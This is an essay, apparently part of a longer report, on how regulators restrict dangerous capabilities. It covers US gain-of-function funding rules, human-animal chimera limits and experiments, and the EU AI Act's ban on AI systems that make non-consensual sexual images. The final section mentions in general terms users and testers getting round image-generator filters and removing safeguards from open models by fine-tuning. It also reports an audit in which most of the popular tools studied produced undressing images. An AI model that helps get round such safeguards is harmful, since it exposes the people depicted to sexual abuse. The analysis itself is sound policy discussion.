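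Even honest experts find forecasts of this kind hard. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, objects that scientists can't always predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment. Her objection appears in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translated report from *Science* that the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) republished.

The word "achieves" extends the ban to unexpected results. An experiment that looked harmless can become forbidden because of its result. The scientist must then stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. This makes the policy more workable than a ban on AI that "could lead to extinction", since a laboratory can discover a dangerous microbe before it has hurt anyone. Nobody can ethically test how well a new virus spreads between people, so researchers still rely on ferrets and mice as proxies. The 2011 and 2022 disputes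 were partly about how much researchers can learn from those animals.

For potential cases, the review is meant to keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. The scientist must submit a plan that changes the experiment so it won't produce a forbidden outcome, along with safeguards such as restricted access to the laboratory. Better containment alone does not seem to be enough. Regulators banning an AI capability could likewise refuse to accept filters as a substitute for removing it.

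The policy is less consistent about benefits. Its opening paragraph says some research should not happen "in any circumstance". But a footnote to the definition says that the contribution of some research to vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the possible harm. If that weighing helps decide whether an experiment counts as dangerous, the ban might not cover an experiment with large enough benefits.

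### Mirror organisms

Another footnote adds the creation of *mirror organisms* to the first outcome. Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, and natural life builds its proteins and DNA from only one form of each component. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise it and natural predators could not digest it, so in theory it could threaten all life on Earth.

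A rule about making "the biological agent" more harmful fits mirror organisms poorly, because there is no existing agent to enhance. The drafters named them anyway, although a definition by outcome should make names unnecessary. For a danger this unusual, they evidently did not want to rely on how scientists would interpret the general words.

虎嗅网 reports that no government had passed a law against such work, and some scientists consider a ban premature. The policy bans "creation" of the organism but doesn't specify how far a laboratory may go in building mirror proteins and other parts that could one day make up a complete cell.

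### Attestations, reviews and penalties

Enforcement begins with the lead researcher, who must decide before applying for federal money whether the project falls into either category and attest to the answer in writing. An official at the university or company certifies the application. If the researcher thinks the project may qualify, an internal panel of at least five experts helps analyse the risks and benefits.

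The funding agency then checks the attestations for the proposals it is considering and looks for dangerous projects that applicants have not identified. It sends potential cases to a single review body for the whole government. Its members will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, and their names will be public. The body has 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security.

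NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that agencies would no longer review the research they fund themselves. That is a real change from the 2017 framework, although the review body only makes recommendations and the agency still decides whether to fund the research. The body also depends on someone identifying the right projects for it to review.

The review body may never learn of a scientist who wrongly answers "no". To find such cases, it can randomly audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, but because that figure is a maximum, it could audit very few and still comply. An auditor would also face the same vague definitions as the scientist, and might struggle to show that an answer was false when experts could reasonably differ.

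Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. These penalties apply to deliberate false attestations and to failing to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly. The government may treat one researcher's violation as a violation by the whole institution.

Future grants and contracts must also describe compliance as "material" to the government's decision to pay. That wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from those who knowingly obtain money by deception, and lets whistleblowers sue on its behalf. The policy creates no new crime, whereas possessing a select agent without registration can lead to prison.

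### Private money and computer models

The ban is a condition on federal funding, so a company using its own money can legally do the same experiments unless another law forbids them. An institution that receives federal life sciences funding must check all its research, including privately funded work, for dangerous or potentially dangerous projects and report them each year, but it doesn't have to stop the privately funded ones. Under these rules, Boston University would have had to report its experiment if the virus met the definition, but could have continued it with its own money.

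Institutions without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and are warned that not doing so may affect their eligibility for that funding later. According to the policy, a ban on all such research would need new legislation.

Bills already before Congress would not clearly cover privately funded laboratories. The Government Accountability Office describes three from early 2025. One would deny federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work, and the other two would create an independent board to approve federal funding. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* (Redfield and Moffit, 2026) supports giving such a board the final decision. That would make review more independent but would still do little about private laboratories.

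The second gap is computational research. Scientists may use federal money to develop biological models and software, and to design new forms of biological agents, as long as the work stays on a computer and involves no country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. A federal grant could therefore pay for the design of a more transmissible virus but not for its construction.

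The exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which includes "an information hazard", meaning knowledge that could itself enable harm, among the possible negative consequences. A detailed design for a dangerous virus seems to be a clear example. But a ban on computational work would have to separate models that help design pathogens from those that help design medicines, and these are often the same models.

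The White House science office must convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) discusses the policy alongside the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up research. That goal of faster research may help explain why officials chose monitoring over restrictions.

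### The dispute over the wording

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), whose members include many of the scientists affected, objected the day after the announcement. ASM (2026) called the distinction between dangerous and potentially dangerous research "ambiguous as written" and argued that broad definitions combined with high penalties would end useful work and leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP News that the government should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research on disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

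Lipsitch's criticism is more telling because he wants strict rules. According to the extract SEJ published, he told *Science* that the policy could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials implement it. Gronvall said she thought the policy was intended to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, experts made similar complaints when the executive order appeared in May 2025, calling its wording vague and overly broad, and Lipsitch supported it only cautiously. The 2026 policy kept much of the order's wording.

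Supporters say the new rule is clearer. ASPR, the preparedness agency within HHS, describes it in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective policies. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, emphasises independent assessment and strong enforcement. In response to fears for vaccines and treatments, HHS says it will continue to fund them, and the policy states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

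The claim of clarity is hard to accept, because a scientist has to judge whether a risk is substantial, merely non-trivial or too small to matter, and then whether the consequences would be significant. A better argument for the policy is that a broad rule lets the review body consider experiments that a narrow one would miss. The 2017 definition was more precise, and it sent four projects to review in over seven years. The review body's decisions could also gradually show scientists where the limits are. For that, the body would have to publish its reasoning, but the policy requires only an annual public report on its recommendations, with sensitive details left out.

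NIH's suspensions under the executive order support the critics' fear of overreach. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous new outbreak. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the pathogens directly. The review body may let many of these projects resume, but by then the researchers will have lost more than a year.

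### What agencies have issued since July

On 28 July 2026, the day of the announcement, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that flagged projects would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. The suspension ends once agencies have issued guidance and the review body has been set up.

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to establish the review body. Its deadline for the guidance is 120 days in one section and 180 in another. NIH used the shorter period, which ended in mid-November, while the longer one runs until 16 January 2027. As of early December, no agency appears to have published its guidance, so scientists still have no official examples of a "substantial" risk.

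Separately, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), issued in August, proposes replacing laboratory safety guidelines on genetically engineered material with a policy on all biohazards. According to NIH's summary (2026), the draft would cover natural microbes that cause human disease as well as modified ones, and would require institutions to report any incident in the two highest levels of containment. Comments closed on 19 October. The draft concerns how laboratories handle dangerous material, and leaves the July policy to define which experiments are forbidden.

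## Human-animal chimeras: measurable limits standing in for a trait nobody can measure

A *chimera* is an organism made of cells from two or more genetically different sources. Each cell keeps the DNA of its source, unlike in a hybrid such as a mule, where every cell contains DNA from both parent species. A human-animal chimera is usually an animal with some human cells, and most are uncontroversial. Researchers have grown human tumours in mice for decades, as NIH's *Next Steps on Research Using Animal Embryos Containing Human Cells* (2016) notes.

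The controversy concerns human *pluripotent* cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. Scientists want to put them into animal embryos, partly to grow human organs in pigs for transplant, but the cells may also settle in unintended places. Regulators feared an animal with something like human awareness, an animal that makes human eggs or sperm, or an animal that looks partly human. A 2011 report from the UK Academy of Medical Sciences singled out the same three areas, according to Medical Xpress' *New report examines the use of animals containing human material* (2011).

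A pathologist can find human sperm with a microscope, and anyone can see a human-looking face, but scientists have no agreed test for awareness, even in an ordinary mouse. An experiment could therefore produce the feared trait without anyone noticing, so regulators have mostly restricted things that an inspector can check.

### What the rules check

In 2005 Greene and colleagues, who were scientists, philosophers and lawyers, proposed six factors for judging grafts of human brain cells into monkeys and apes: the proportion of human cells, the animal's stage of development, its species, the size of its brain, where the cells settle, and whether the brain is diseased. Regulators have relied most on stage of development and species.

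The embryo's stage matters because human pluripotent cells added early, before the embryo's own cells have specialised, can spread to any organ, including the brain, ovaries and testes. During *gastrulation*, the embryo sorts its cells into three layers that go on to form different tissues. Human cells added later tend to stay closer to where scientists put them. In September 2015, the NIH stopped funding research that puts human pluripotent cells into any vertebrate embryo before gastrulation (NIH, 2015).

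The limit on species is based on the assumption that a monkey's brain needs less change than a mouse's to become human-like. The National Academies (2007) advised against putting human embryonic stem cells into primate *blastocysts* (embryos about a week old). NIH (2009) made this a condition of funding and extended it to adult cells reprogrammed to become pluripotent.

The 2009 guidelines also bar breeding animals whose human cells may have reached the germ line, the cells that become eggs and sperm. If two such mice mated, they could in theory conceive a human embryo inside a mouse. This is the best designed of the limits because it directly prevents the feared outcome, places little burden on researchers, and works without anyone knowing whether a particular mouse has human sperm.

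The 2016 proposal would have moved NIH towards judging the trait itself. An internal committee would have reviewed experiments on early embryos, and experiments at later stages of development in which human cells might make a "substantial contribution" to an animal's brain or substantially change how it works. NIH gave no percentage for "substantial", and it left rodents out of the brain review. It also proposed slightly widening the bars on primate embryos and breeding. NIH's *Human Stem Cell Research*, part of its grants policy, still lists the 2009 bars and the 2015 pause, so the pause, which was meant to last while officials considered the subject, has now lasted more than eleven years.

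Researchers who opposed the pause argued that it blocked valuable work. Stanford Medicine (2015) gave the example of an animal engineered to lack a pancreas, in which human cells might grow one. Animals with cells from a patient with sickle-cell disease might also let scientists test drugs before giving them to people.

Britain chose expert judgement over fixed limits. The Academy spent 18 months taking evidence and commissioned a public dialogue, according to Progress Educational Trust. It then sorted experiments into three categories:

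- Most raise no special issues and need only the ordinary licence for animal research.
- Some need review by a national expert body. They include experiments that might make an animal's brain more human-like, produce human eggs or sperm, or give it features people regard as distinctively human, and those that add human genes or cells to primates.
- A few should not go ahead for now. They include breeding animals that may have human eggs or sperm, giving a primate enough human brain cells to risk human-like behaviour, and normally growing early embryos that mix human and primate cells beyond 14 days.

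The second category names the feared traits directly and relies on experts to recognise them. It is also the only one of these schemes to cover appearance, which needs no proxy because people can see it. The Home Office based its guidance on the report, according to the Academy of Medical Sciences' *Government adopts Academy recommendations*. The UK government's *Guidance on the use of human material in animals* (2016) has had no listed update since.

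The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body, revised its guidelines in 2021. It recommends specialist review before anyone gestates an animal embryo containing human pluripotent cells. It rules out transferring such an embryo to the womb of a woman or an ape. It also rules out breeding chimeras that could have human eggs or sperm.

| Rule | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
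|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines, 2009 | Condition of NIH funding | In force |
| NIH pause, 2015 | Condition of NIH funding | In force, with no end date |
| NIH proposal, 2016 | None | Never adopted |
| UK Academy categories, 2011 | Guidance for licensing animal experiments | In use since 2016 |
| Japanese guidelines, 2019 | Issued under a 2000 law on cloning | In force |
| ISSCR guidelines, 2021 | Professional standard | In force, with 2025 changes on embryo models |

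### What legislatures have banned

Criminal bans are narrower, and most apply to mixtures made from a human embryo. Canada and Germany forbid adding animal cells to one. Under Japan's cloning law, placing such a mixture in a womb is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. British law requires a licence to create "human admixed embryos" and forbids placing one in a woman. An embryo that mixes human and animal DNA meets that definition only if the animal DNA doesn't predominate, so a pig embryo with a few human cells falls outside it.

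The United States has no federal statute on chimeras, and the NIH limits, like those on gain-of-function research, do not cover privately funded experiments. State law can still forbid such experiments. Louisiana and Arizona have criminal laws that come close to banning a trait. Their definition of a "human-animal hybrid" includes an animal in which human eggs or sperm develop, and an animal whose brain derives "wholly or predominantly" from human neural tissue. A laboratory could measure how much of a brain is human, but neither statute specifies whether to count cells, weigh tissue or look only at certain regions.

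### The 14-day limit

The best-known limit in this field is the 14-day rule for research on ordinary human embryos, which Britain's Warnock committee proposed in 1984 and Parliament adopted in 1990. At about that age the *primitive streak* appears, a faint line of cells that marks the start of gastrulation. The embryo has no nervous tissue yet, and it rarely splits into twins after this point. The committee's members disagreed about when an embryo begins to matter morally, but most could accept a limit that a technician could check with a calendar and a microscope.

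The 14-day limit barely restricted scientists for three decades, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016 two teams reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Pressure to extend it followed. In 2021 the ISSCR stopped prohibiting longer culture and called for public discussion instead. Britain's fertility regulator proposed extending the limit to 28 days in 2024, but British law still sets it at 14.

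Japan applied the same limit to animal embryos containing human cells. Under guidelines from 2001, researchers could grow them only until the primitive streak appeared, or for 14 days at most, and could not transfer them to a womb, according to Mizuno and colleagues (2015). The day count makes little sense for small animals, which develop quickly, so the streak was the real limit for them. A mouse embryo forms its streak after about a week, and by day 14 it has a beating heart and a developing brain and is less than a week from birth.

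In March 2019 Japan's education and science ministry dropped both restrictions. An official told AFP that the 14-day rule had reflected concern over "the vague line between human beings and animals", and that the ministry now saw "technically zero risk" of creating a mixed organism (Inquirer Technology's *Japan OKs research using human cells in animals*). CiRA, Kyoto University's stem cell institute, calls the possibility quite low but does not rule it out, which seems more defensible for a trait that no one can measure.

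The replacement rules limit what researchers do with the animals. MEXT's *Guidelines on the Handling of Specified Embryos* (2019) allow scientists to transfer the embryos to an animal's womb and bring them to term. Scientists may not transfer them to a woman, mate the resulting animals or use any human eggs or sperm the work produces for fertilisation. They must also take measures to prevent the birth of a hybrid. Each project needs the opinion of an ethics board, and the researcher must notify the minister. The 14-day limit still applies to cloned human embryos, and time spent frozen doesn't count towards it.

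Hiromitsu Nakauchi, who had long wanted to grow human organs in animals, was the first researcher to win government support under the new rules. Scientific American's *Japan Approves First Human-Animal Embryo Experiments* describes his plan to grow human cells in mouse and rat embryos and transfer them to surrogate mothers. Press reports at the time said the team would suspend the work if human cells made up more than 30 percent of a rodent's brain. That figure is easy to check, but nobody had evidence that a mouse becomes human-like at 30 percent rather than at 10 or 60. Katarina Zimmer's *Bioethicists Concerned over Japan's Chimera Embryo Regulations* reports that some bioethicists thought the ministry had paid too little attention to public concerns.

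### Mice that learned faster

If the proxies work, animals that have more human cells, or received them earlier, should come closest to the feared trait. A few experiments allow a rough check.

Han and colleagues (2013), at the University of Rochester, injected newborn mice with human cells that develop into glia, the cells that support neurons. Many of the injected cells became astrocytes, a type of glia that is much larger in people than in mice. The human astrocytes kept their size and passed calcium signals about three times as fast as mouse astrocytes. As adults, the mice learned a maze faster than ordinary mice, were better at noticing that an object had moved, and learned more quickly to fear a place or a sound linked to a shock.

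The researchers gave other mice the equivalent cells from mice, and those animals did not improve. Extra glia alone can't explain the result, so a count of transplanted cells that ignored their species would have missed the relevant difference. Counting cells at the time of injection is also unreliable. In a 2014 study from the same laboratory, about 300,000 injected human cells multiplied to about 12 million within a year and displaced most of the mouse's own glia.

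The study shows that human cells can improve an animal's mental abilities without triggering any of the NIH limits, which didn't apply because the mice were already born and nobody needed to breed them. But learning a maze faster is very different from having human-like awareness, and a mouse that learns faster may have no richer experience than a slow one, so the study can't show whether that trait changed.

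### Human cells in monkey embryos

Tan and colleagues (2021), working largely in Kunming, China, injected six-day-old monkey embryos with 25 human pluripotent cells each. A day later, they found human cells in 132 embryos. After ten days 103 were still developing, but by day 19 only three survived. The team ended the experiment without transferring any embryos to a womb. Human cells remained common in the embryos that lived.

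Some of the same researchers had earlier put human cells into pig embryos and let them develop in sows for three to four weeks. They found roughly one human cell for every 100,000 pig cells. The methods differed, so the comparison is loose, but human cells seem to do better in species more closely related to us, which supports using the host species as a proxy. The results also support the concern about timing, since human cells added this early contributed to several of the embryo's tissues.

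The monkey embryos had no functioning brain, so the experiment tested where human cells can go and revealed nothing about awareness. NIH could not have funded the work, and British regulators would normally have refused to let the embryos develop past 14 days. But the ISSCR guidelines allow researchers to grow chimeric embryos of this kind in a dish if they report the work to an oversight committee.

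### Human brain tissue in rats and mice

The most direct test of the brain proxies came from Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford. In *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids*, Revah, Gore and colleagues (2022) transplanted *organoids*, small balls of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells, into a region of the rat brain that processes touch. The rats were two to three days old. Pașca told Stanford Medicine (2022) that the operation would almost certainly have failed in adult rats, because the brain forms most of its connections early in life.

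The grafts grew until they filled about a third of one side of the brain. Touching the rats' whiskers activated some of the human neurons. The team trained rats to lick a spout for water when a blue light switched on the human cells, which showed that the grafts could influence behaviour. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the human neurons kept many of their electrical and structural properties but were not arranged in columns like the rat neurons around them. In tests of memory and anxiety, the rats performed like ordinary rats.

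Human tissue filling a third of a brain hemisphere made no measurable difference to memory, whereas human glia had improved memory in mice. The two laboratories used different species and tests, so the results don't show which kind of cell affects memory more. But they suggest that the amount of human tissue in an animal's brain is a poor guide to its abilities.

In September 2026 the Stanford group went further by breeding mice without most of their cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain involved in reasoning and memory, and putting human organoids into the empty space soon after the mice were born. *Xenocortical mice*, a commentary, explains that human tissue normally competes badly in a rodent brain because the host's neurons develop faster. Without most of the cortex, the human tissue faced much less competition. Each mouse received a graft of millions of human cells, according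 to NPR's *Mice with human brain cells offer a tool to study disease* (2026).

Scientists disagree about how much the human tissue does. Stanford Report's *Researchers create advanced model for studying brain development, disorders* (2026) describes working connections that reach the spinal cord, and a type of nerve cell that researchers had previously seen only in brains at autopsy. Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich found the anatomical evidence good but thought the team had not demonstrated functional integration. He noted that the tissue stayed immature, with activity like that of a developing brain. Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research said scientists don't yet know enough to tell whether the tissue reproduces human brain properties or only resembles them superficially. Both commented for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study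 on human derived brain organoids in mice*.

These mice show the main flaw in the limit on timing. It is hard to control where cells end up if they are added before gastrulation, so the limit works to keep human cells from spreading where they aren't wanted, including into eggs and sperm. But it does not restrict how human a brain becomes. Scientists achieved by far the largest human contribution to a living animal's brain by operating on rodents after birth, and even the review that NIH proposed in 2016 would have exempted rodents.

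### What moral status depends on

Some of the difficulty is philosophical. People disagree about what would make a chimera matter more morally than the animal it came from, so they disagree about what the proxies should track.

Philosophers such as Peter Singer base moral concern on *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. An ordinary mouse is already sentient, so human neurons raise a new problem only if they let the animal suffer more. On this view, the rules give too much weight to human-likeness and too little to suffering. *Beyond human dignity concerns* (Ishii, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in policy. The United States, Japan and China all generally require measures against chimeras that might acquire or offend human dignity, but they differ widely in their concern for the animals' wellbeing.

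Others tie full moral status to more complex abilities, such as self-awareness or making plans. On that view, faster learning in a mouse would be a weak warning sign, and a large human graft in a monkey would be a more serious one. Robert Streiffer argued in 2005 that giving an animal a higher status would not wrong it, but continuing to treat it as a laboratory animal would. Regulators could avoid that wrong by changing how they protect chimeras instead of banning them.

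Other people object to the mixture itself, because they believe that human beings have a special dignity or that blurring the boundary between species will confuse our moral obligations. They don't need a measure of awareness, because they object to the presence of human cells in certain organs, which a cell count measures quite well. They have trouble explaining why a human tumour in a mouse is acceptable, unless they give special weight to the brain, the face and the reproductive organs.

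Defenders of the rules can reply that regulators don't have to settle any of this, because a limit that is too strict only delays or prevents some research, while one that is too loose might let a laboratory create a being with a strong claim to protection and then experiment on it. Jonathan Birch argues more generally in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) for precautions in proportion to the risk wherever sentience is a realistic possibility. The 14-day rule shows that an imprecise line can hold for decades while people disagree about the reasons for it.

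That reply is persuasive as long as the proxy errs on the side of caution. A cautious rule may block some harmless experiments, but it should not miss those closest to the danger. The NIH pause blocks funding for an early pig embryo meant to grow a human pancreas, even if scientists could keep the human cells out of its brain, but it misses a mouse whose cortex is largely human.

Reviewing each experiment and monitoring the animals afterwards would handle such cases better. Schäfer says the ISSCR guidelines already require extra expert review and continued monitoring for transplants into animals after birth. Monitoring can detect pain, seizures or unusual behaviour, but observers would still have to decide which behaviour, if any, is a sign of human-like awareness. The Stanford team took bioethical advice beforehand and convened an outside committee that included patient representatives,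 although NIH's limits on chimeras did not require this.

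## The European ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies can still sell a model that is able to make such images if their safeguards reliably prevent it from doing so. Legislators could write a rule about the trait itself because an image generator's results are easy to see, whereas regulators of chimeras have had to rely on proxies for the trait they fear most, which nobody can observe.

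### How the ban differs from the older ones

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices. The original entries, which have applied since February 2025, mostly ban particular uses of AI. One forbids social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them unfairly as a result. Others restrict collecting face images in bulk from the internet and recognising emotions at work or in schools, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The underlying technology stays legal, so a company may sell emotion-reading software to market researchers, but not to an employer who wants to use it on staff.

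The new entries, points (ba) and (bb), come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a law meant mainly to simplify and postpone other parts of the AI Act. Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, regardless of consent.

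The law describes the banned content in unusual detail. Recital 12, part of its explanatory preamble, lists the body parts that count as intimate and excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies and partial nudity that leaves those parts covered. Software may brighten an existing nude photo or change its background, but it may not expose more of the body. Medical imaging and tools for trying on clothes remain legal if they expose nothing intimate or the person consents. These definitions are far easier for an inspector to apply than the phrase "significant negative societal consequences" in American gain-of-function policy.

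### What prompted the law

"Nudify" apps analyse the contours of a clothed person in a photo and replace the person's body with a synthetic naked one (Batista Cabanas, 2026, *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?*). They have been spreading for years and are now simple enough for children to use (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew the most public attention after its users made huge numbers of sexual images of people without their consent in early 2026, including images of children.

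Members of the European Parliament pushed for a ban, and legislators added it to the simplification law. Michael McNamara, who helped lead Parliament's work on the bill, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law and thought the bill was a chance to fill it.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a brief published by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, criticises existing EU rules for mostly taking effect after someone had made an image. It also criticises them for depending on victims to find and report images and for setting no fixed deadline for platforms to remove them, whereas American and British rules now allow 48 hours. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs. They found 46 women, about one in six of the female MEPs, and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography.

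That figure includes only eight MEPs, all women, who appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Others were counted because their portrait or biography appeared beside a link to a nudify app, or because they appeared in search results for material that might no longer exist.

### The test in Article 5(1a)

Article 5(1a) sets different conditions for *providers*, who put a system on the market or into service, and *deployers*, who use one. To decide whether a provider has broken the ban, a regulator would have to answer up to four questions:

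1. Is making the banned material the system's intended purpose? If so, supplying the system is illegal.
2. If not, do its design, training, capabilities or features make that material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome"?
3. Can a user get that outcome without "significant technical modification"?
4. Does the system lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report?

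A provider whose system has another purpose breaks the ban only if the answers to the second, third and fourth questions are all yes.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making the banned material. A designer who draws landscapes with an image generator that lacks safeguards does not break the ban, nor does one who gets a banned image by accident. A designer who bypasses a generator's strong safeguards to make a banned image does break it, even though the provider may have complied fully.

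It is less clear whether the ban applies to private individuals. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital rights group, Alexandersson (2026) concludes that someone who makes a sexual image without consent on a home computer breaches Article 5. That seems doubtful, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Alexandersson expects national criminal law to handle most of these cases anyway, and recital 15 allows for such prosecutions.

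The article does not define "reproducible", but the word most naturally means that an inspector should be able to get the banned material repeatedly, not just once. Together with the third question, this limits how hard a tester may try. Testers may reword prompts and use foreseeable tricks to get round a filter, but they probably may not retrain the model extensively. Any capability ban needs such a limit, because testers who may change a model as much as they like can eventually make it do almost anything.

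The ban applies to supply and use. According to recital 12, it "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. A laboratory can therefore train a model that can make realistic nudes and sell it with adequate safeguards. American gain-of-function policy seems to allow less reliance on containment as a substitute for restricting the research itself. The difference is reasonable because a provider can repair a filter that fails, even though the failure can let someone seriously harm a victim, while nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread.

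### Three products under the test

A website that only undresses people in uploaded photos would fail at the first question. Its operator might reply that the service is only for people who agree to it, and that users must tick a box to confirm consent. But under recital 12, providers of systems intended for intimate images should offer a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown, and a ticked box records only what the uploader claims. Even if a court accepted the operator's stated purpose, images of people who had not agreed would be easily foreseeable, and a tick box would do little to prevent them.

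A general image model that a company sells for making posters and product photos may have learned from enough pictures of people to make a realistic nude. The company needs safeguards because this result is foreseeable, even though it is not the model's purpose. Examples in Recital 12 include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and detecting abusive users. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block requests to show a person naked, although users can get around these blocks.

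One successful method of getting round the filters probably wouldn't make this product illegal, but failing to fix a known method probably would, because the safeguards must also correct misuse that people report. The product could therefore become illegal without any change to the model, because a new method had become widely known.

The hardest case is an open-weight model that users *fine-tune*, or train further on their own material. The original developer's safeguards must withstand foreseeable misuse, but they don't have to withstand significant technical modification. The law does not specify whether deleting a separate filter or installing a small add-on made by someone else counts as significant modification. The developer must also respond to reported misuse, but only in ways that are reasonable given how it released the model. It cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

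According to Köver, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. Alexandersson agrees that a person who fine-tunes a model to undress people becomes a provider, and adds that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to Article 5. He is less sure whether the ban reaches people who distribute only a model's parameters, because it covers AI systems and a file with no interface may not count as one.

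Campaigners had asked for some protection for the original developers. According to Köver, the civil society group AlgorithmWatch warned that making developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Dividing responsibility according to who made the harmful change seems a fair answer, though it will work less well when that person is anonymous.

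Some tools that people build on open models are much easier to classify. In July 2026, the non-profit AI Forensics audited popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and run them online. Seven of the top nine undressed a woman in response to a plain six-word prompt, and only 3 percent of the audited tools had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). These tools work through a web page, so they look like complete systems. Nobody had to modify them to get these images, which suggests that their providers would fail the test unless they have since added safeguards.

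### What counts as "reasonable and adequate"

For companies that sell general image tools, the outcome depends almost entirely on the fourth question. Article 5 can be criticized for not defining "reasonable and adequate", since a company that misjudges the phrase could be fined tens of millions of euros.

The European Union's drafters wrote in recital 12 that safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of banned material, taking foreseeable misuse into account. In recital 14, the drafters argue that the ban is proportionate because this flexible wording does not demand perfection from providers whose systems have legitimate purposes.

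The state of the art gives regulators something to compare a product with, and the standard rises as the best companies improve their filters. But nobody has specified whether a filter may let through one attempt in a hundred or only one in a million. The recital is also more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't let them override its articles, so a company that relies on the recital's softer wording takes a risk.

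A fixed failure rate would have been hard to write into the law, because the number of banned images testers obtain depends on the prompts they try, and people constantly find new ways around filters. The select agent rules can limit toxins by weight because a milligram is the same in every laboratory. Regulators could create a similarly consistent measure for image systems by publishing a standard set of prompts with a maximum failure rate, then updating both as filters and the ways around them change.

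That kind of detail belongs in guidance, and companies don't have final guidance yet. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans as they took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The Commission says its guidelines on the older prohibitions are non-binding and that authoritative interpretation is left to the EU's Court of Justice. Companies may therefore have no reliable account of what "adequate" means until there is a court case.

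Until then, companies have a reason to block images that the law permits. Alexandersson argues that a tool can hardly verify whether the person in a photo has consented, so firms will censor too much rather than risk enormous fines. A provider could avoid the problem by refusing all realistic nudity, even though the law allows images of consenting adults and of people who don't exist. His prediction is plausible, but the ban is too new for anyone to have measured whether firms are censoring too much. He also warns that users may turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad.

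### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €1 billion could owe up to €70 million, while a small nudify business with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000. Providers whose only product is illegal may well face the smallest fines. An order to withdraw the product would hurt them more, if a regulator can find them and enforce it.

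National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office supervises systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines. Grok's use on X appears to fall under the AI Office, while a specialised nudify site would usually fall to a national authority. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

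By December, countries were at very different stages of preparation. Germany gave the job to its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to a newspaper report that Köver cites. Ireland's AI office was five months old. Austria had not named an authority, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the first day of the ban, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevent nudify apps from spreading through their services. Google, Apple and Meta have offices, assets and lawyers in Europe, so regulators can put pressure on them even when an app's owner is hard to trace.

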